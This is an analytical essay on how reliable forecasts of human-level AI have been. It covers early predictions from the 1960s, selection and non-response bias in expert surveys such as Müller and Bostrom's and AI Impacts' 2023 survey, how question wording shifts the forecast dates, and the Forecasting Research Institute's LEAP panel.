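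Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, is the best example of an early sceptic. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines taking over was a long way in the future, if it ever came. He did not say how long, so this was not a timeline prediction. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered bets that a computer would eventually read print and handwriting faster than people. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long everyone would have to wait, and added, "Will I live so long?" Pierce declined to give a forecast of his own.

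However, Muehlhauser found no other pessimistic forecasts by AI scientists of the period in the time he had. His explanation is plausible for the years before 1972, but the lack of forecasts could also mean that most of these scientists had no opinion about dates.

### Should we discount today's forecasts?

Several prominent people who volunteered short timelines for AI between the late 1950s and about 1970 were wrong by decades. This early record doesn't show that AI forecasts have always been too optimistic, as people often claim when they argue for discounting current ones.

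Few people seem to have concluded during the AI boom of the 1980s that human-level AI was near. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about expert systems, which were programs that applied specialist knowledge to narrow tasks. One of them helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. Companies and investors did expect too much from these products.

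Many AI researchers had also learned from the earlier failures. They introduced the term "AI winter", for a collapse of interest and funding, at a 1984 panel where senior scientists urged their colleagues not to raise expectations too high again. AGIRecord puts 1985 in the middle of the second AI winter, but the AI industry was still growing rapidly then, from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

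Even if a discount is reasonable, its size depends on which past forecasters we use. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI arrives in 2030. We can then divide the actual wait by the wait a past forecaster predicted, and multiply a current prediction of ten years by that ratio.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio | "Ten years" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 20 years | 70 years | 3.5 | 35 years |
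| Good, 1962 | 16 years | 68 years | 4.3 | 43 years |
| Good, 1970 | 24 years | 60 years | 2.5 | 25 years |
| Median answer in Michie's poll, 1972 | 50 years | 58 years | 1.2 | 12 years |

A list of famous failures would include the first three forecasts but not the last, and so would suggest multiplying the number of years in a current forecast by at least 2.5. The poll suggests adding only a couple of years. The poll's result depends on the assumed arrival date. If human-level AI did not arrive until 2100, even the median answer in 1972 would have been too short by a factor of 2.6.

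Simon's and Good's errors are mainly a reason to discount predictions from people like them, who volunteer bold dates for a technology they are helping to develop. Those errors are a much weaker reason to discount a survey median. They also don't show how large the discount should be now, since they were made by a few people sixty years ago and AI experts have recently tended to underestimate progress.

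We can also judge a forecast by the arguments for and against it, as people could in the 1960s. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the AI methods of the time, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the field then for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes it hard to be sure.

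## Do surveys avoid the selection problem?

Surveys should have less selection bias than volunteered predictions, because even people with dull or unpopular opinions can answer quickly and anonymously. Most people also decide whether to take part before they see the question about dates, so the date they expect is less likely to affect that decision.

If it has no effect at all, a low response rate only makes the sample smaller. Non-response bias arises when the people who reply expect a different date from those who don't. For the average horizon,

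bias = covariance of horizon and chance of replying ÷ average chance of replying

Suppose half of a profession expects human-level AI in 20 years and the other half in 60, so the average forecast is 40 years. If 20% of the first half and 10% of the second half reply to a survey, the average answer is about 33 years. If 65% and 55% reply, it is about 38. The gap in response rates is ten percentage points in both surveys, but the error in the average is four times as large in the first. Among people with 30 years left to live, 50% expect to see human-level AI, but the first survey would show 67% and the second 54%.

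### Choosing whom to ask

A survey can be biased even if everyone responds, because the researchers choose whom to invite. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that matches or beats an ordinary person in the majority of professions, a lower standard than in later surveys. They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" so that the questionnaire would not seem to belong to one camp.

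| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People at the AGI conferences expected HLMI about ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did. The conference group made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied, and its median is the same as the overall median. If every group had replied at the same rate, the overall median would probably have been closer to 2050.

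Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, so the participants knew who was writing to them. That may explain why so many replied better than enthusiasm does. The philosophy conference attracted many critics of bold claims about AI, and its participants still replied far more often than the most-cited authors did.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, made a similar comparison in 2018. They approached people at random at two general AI conferences in Stockholm and at a human-level AI conference in Prague that included the annual AGI meeting, then emailed the survey to those who agreed. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The Prague group gave earlier dates in every scenario and were more certain of them, even after the researchers controlled for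 job, region and gender.

By the paper's own counts, the Prague group, who were interested in AGI, were if anything slightly less likely to finish the survey than the Stockholm group. It lists 45 completed surveys from 120 addresses in Prague (37.5%) and 119 from 286 in Stockholm (41.6%). These counts conflict with the completion rates it gives, 50.6% for Prague and 37.5% for the general conferences, which would suggest that people interested in AGI are keener to answer. The paper also doesn't report how many people refused to give an address.

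Some surveys barely choose their respondents. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe one by Toby Walsh, who put the same question to two groups of experts and to online readers of an article about a poker-playing AI. The expert groups' medians were 2065 and 2061, and the readers' was 2039. The readers may have expected AI sooner because they knew less about it, or because people who expect AI soon are more likely to read such articles.

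However, an unrepresentative group does not always give an unrepresentative date. *Futures with Digital Minds* recruited its 67 experts through research groups, professional contacts and similar networks, and warns that they probably include too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The experts gave a 50% chance of digital minds by 2050. The paper cites a larger, more representative survey of AI researchers, whose median date for AI with subjective experience was also 2050. The two surveys defined the event slightly differently, so the match could be a coincidence.

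### What happened when researchers chased the people who had not replied

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought high-level machine intelligence was unlikely or a confused idea would ignore the questionnaire. Their invitation asked recipients to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was futile or misguided. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at their earlier philosophy conference, still refused, writing that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

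Dreyfus could have answered "never", but he objected to being asked at all, so better answer options would not have captured his opinion.

To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 11 at random from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to answer. One person from the first group and two from the second replied.

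| Group | Pressed | New replies | 50% date compared with the group's median | Compared with its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 11 | 1 | 55 years later | 9 years earlier |
| Most-cited authors | 17 | 2 | 25 years earlier | 47 years earlier |

They found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

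The first row contains a mistake. The philosophy group's median was 2048 and its mean was 2092, so the row gives two conflicting dates for the new answer, 2103 and 2083. The second is more likely, since changing the difference from the median to 35 years would make the figures agree. Either way, this person expected HLMI decades later than the typical member of the group. The answer looks early only when compared with the mean, which a few very distant dates had inflated.

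Two of the three new replies were earlier than the typical answer, and one was much later. Even if 70% of all non-respondents expected HLMI later than their group's median, two or more of three random replies would be earlier about one time in five. The three were also not a random sample of the 28, since they were the ones who gave in and answered. The check provides no information about the other 25, who, like Dreyfus, did not reply.

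There is better evidence that some sceptics took part. About 18% of respondents, or 30 people, ticked an option saying that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Yet only seven ticked "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Perhaps some misread one of the questions, or felt they should give a year because the question asked for one. The researchers left the seven out of their medians, although a median can include "never" answers.

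### Paying people to answer

AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to avoid the selection problem by contacting everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. The researchers found email addresses for 20,066 people, 92% of those they looked for. Their emails reached 18,459 people, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

The researchers first tested a $50 payment on a small group. It raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes. Payment should reduce the selection problem because it attracts people who have no interest in the subject. The emails described the survey only as being about the future of AI progress, but they linked to the earlier surveys, which had received a lot of publicity, so some recipients could have guessed the questions.

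The researchers then used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Most of these characteristics were not significantly connected with the date people gave for HLMI, but region was. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and made up about 39% of those whose region the paper reports. If their response rate was also 84% of the average, their true share would be about 46%, and correcting for this would move the average date earlier by less than a year.

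This check is much larger than Müller and Bostrom's, but it compares people's backgrounds rather than their views. Two researchers with the same age, university and citation count may make predictions that differ by fifty years, and the one who finds the question silly may be the one who doesn't answer the survey.

People with an interest in the subject may well be overrepresented among the respondents. As some reassurance, the paper reports that only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10.3% about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. But these figures count only the highest answer. Another table shows that 1,113 people, or 40% of all respondents, had given the social impacts "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, compared with 621 who had given them little or very little. Nobody knows the figure for the researchers who did not reply. Overrepresentation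 would bias the dates only if interested people expect HLMI earlier or later than their colleagues.

People can also drop out after they have seen the questions. In 2023, 492 people (15% of those who opened the survey) answered nothing. Those who started mostly carried on, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Dropout was higher in the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Of its 524 respondents (a 20% response rate), 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, perhaps partly because a technical error had left some questions out of some questionnaires. The survey got usable forecasts for HLMI from 289 people, or 11% of those contacted.

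### Every task and every occupation

Even with a perfect sample, a survey's results would depend on which question respondents were given. In the 2023 survey, some respondents answered a question about HLMI, which covers every task, and others answered one about the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Labour is fully automated when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

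An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Respondents have put it decades later in all three surveys that asked both questions:

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
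| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain the gap, but the survey doesn't define it that way.

Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests this and several other explanations. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before they reached the question on full automation, respondents also estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking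 about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

The choice of question can reverse a trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Depending on which result they saw, a reader could conclude that researchers had hardly changed their minds or that they had become much more pessimistic about progress.

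The 2023 survey also estimated the date indirectly, by asking people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extrapolating at the same speed gave a median of 19 years until their own areas reached human level. This is much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. It is only a rough check, because progress in existing research areas may not add up to machines that can do everything.

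### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

Both surveys also asked about HLMI in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. Someone with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both questions.

In 2019, asking for the year produced horizons 57% shorter than asking for the probability. In 2023, the horizon was 17 years when the question asked for the year and 34 when it asked for the probability, giving dates of about 2040 and 2057. The researchers don't know which wording is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight, which produced the well-known date of 2047.

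For a lifetime test, the wording of the question can matter more than who replied. A person who was fifty in 2023 and can expect to live to 80 would die in 2053. The table shows the lifetime gap for this person if they share the group's view under each wording.

| Question | 50% date | Lifetime gap |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, asked for the year | 2040 | −13 |
| HLMI, both wordings combined | 2047 | −6 |
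| HLMI, asked for the probability | 2057 | +4 |
| Full automation of labour | 2116 | +63 |

Depending on how the question is worded, the same person expects to live to see human-level AI, to die just before it arrives, or to die more than sixty years too early. One wording puts the predicted date within five years of the person's death, as Maes's pattern requires. A count like Sotala's could give quite different results if everyone had answered another version of the question.

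The calculation behind the survey dates adds uncertainty. The researchers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. If someone gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 35% within 40, their 50% date must be more than 40 years away, but they never gave that date, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. The published date is the year in which the average of all these curves reaches 50%, so we can't use it to work out how many respondents expected to live to see HLMI.

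Framing distorts comparisons between older and younger respondents less, because the researchers assigned the wordings at random. Each wording should have gone to a similar mix of ages, so age can be compared with horizon among people who answered the same question. The size of any age effect would still depend on the wording. If one wording halves everyone's horizon, it also halves the number of years by which the horizon falls with age.

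### Asking the same people again

The predicted HLMI date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and part of this change could in principle have come from different people replying. Asking the same people again removes this problem, and can also show whether they keep predicting the same date or the same number of years away.

It is difficult to keep the same people in a survey over time. When the 2019 survey recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016, 84 replied, and the researchers could match only 49 to their earlier answers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates made up 29% of those who did not reply but 14% of those who did. People who studied in Asia tend to give earlier dates, so the respondents who remained probably expected HLMI later than the original group did.

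LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, is a more ambitious attempt and runs for three years. The institute recruited prominent or proven people from particular groups. Of the panel's 68 economists, 54 are professors and 30 come from the top 50 economics institutions. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 119 people who work on AI policy.

The panel's members were chosen rather than randomly sampled, and they had to accept a far bigger commitment than a 16-minute questionnaire. Most of the 1,400 members of the public on the panel had been especially engaged participants in previous research. The institute reweights their answers to match the American population, which can correct for characteristics such as age but not for how much people enjoy forecasting.

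The panel doesn't seem to be full of people who expect superintelligence very soon, though. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI lab leaders' warnings.

The panel's monthly waves have so far covered different subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave, which was about AI's effects on research and on technology companies. Members updated an answer from the first wave only in the eighth, which the institute reported in June 2026. The eighth wave also asked about AGI. If the institute asks the same people the same AGI question each year, it will have the repeated individual predictions that the MIRI dataset lacks.

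There is less to report from surveys of AI authors. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one, although Portfolio reports the later one from December 2024.

One LEAP question shows how hard it is to word a forecasting question well. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. A critic objected that people who expected less than this had no way to say so. One of the researchers replied that "best match" also covers any slower outcome, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. That is a fair defence of using the question to sort people into three groups, but the answers can't show how far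 below the slow scenario respondents expect progress to fall.

A more serious criticism was that the Forecasting Research Institute had reported forecasts of vote shares as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 60% chance, and thinks everyone on the panel would vote for that scenario if it happened and nobody would vote for it otherwise. She could reasonably enter either 100%, the most likely vote share, or 60%, the average share. The institute accepted the point and revised its report and its Effective Altruism Forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

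The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. A forecaster who accepts that date and shares the experts' 80% confidence in the assumption gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. If he is 55 in 2026 and expects to live to 80, the 2050 date falls a year before his expected death. Someone collecting predictions who recorded that date would count him as expecting to see AGI, although he thinks he probably won't.
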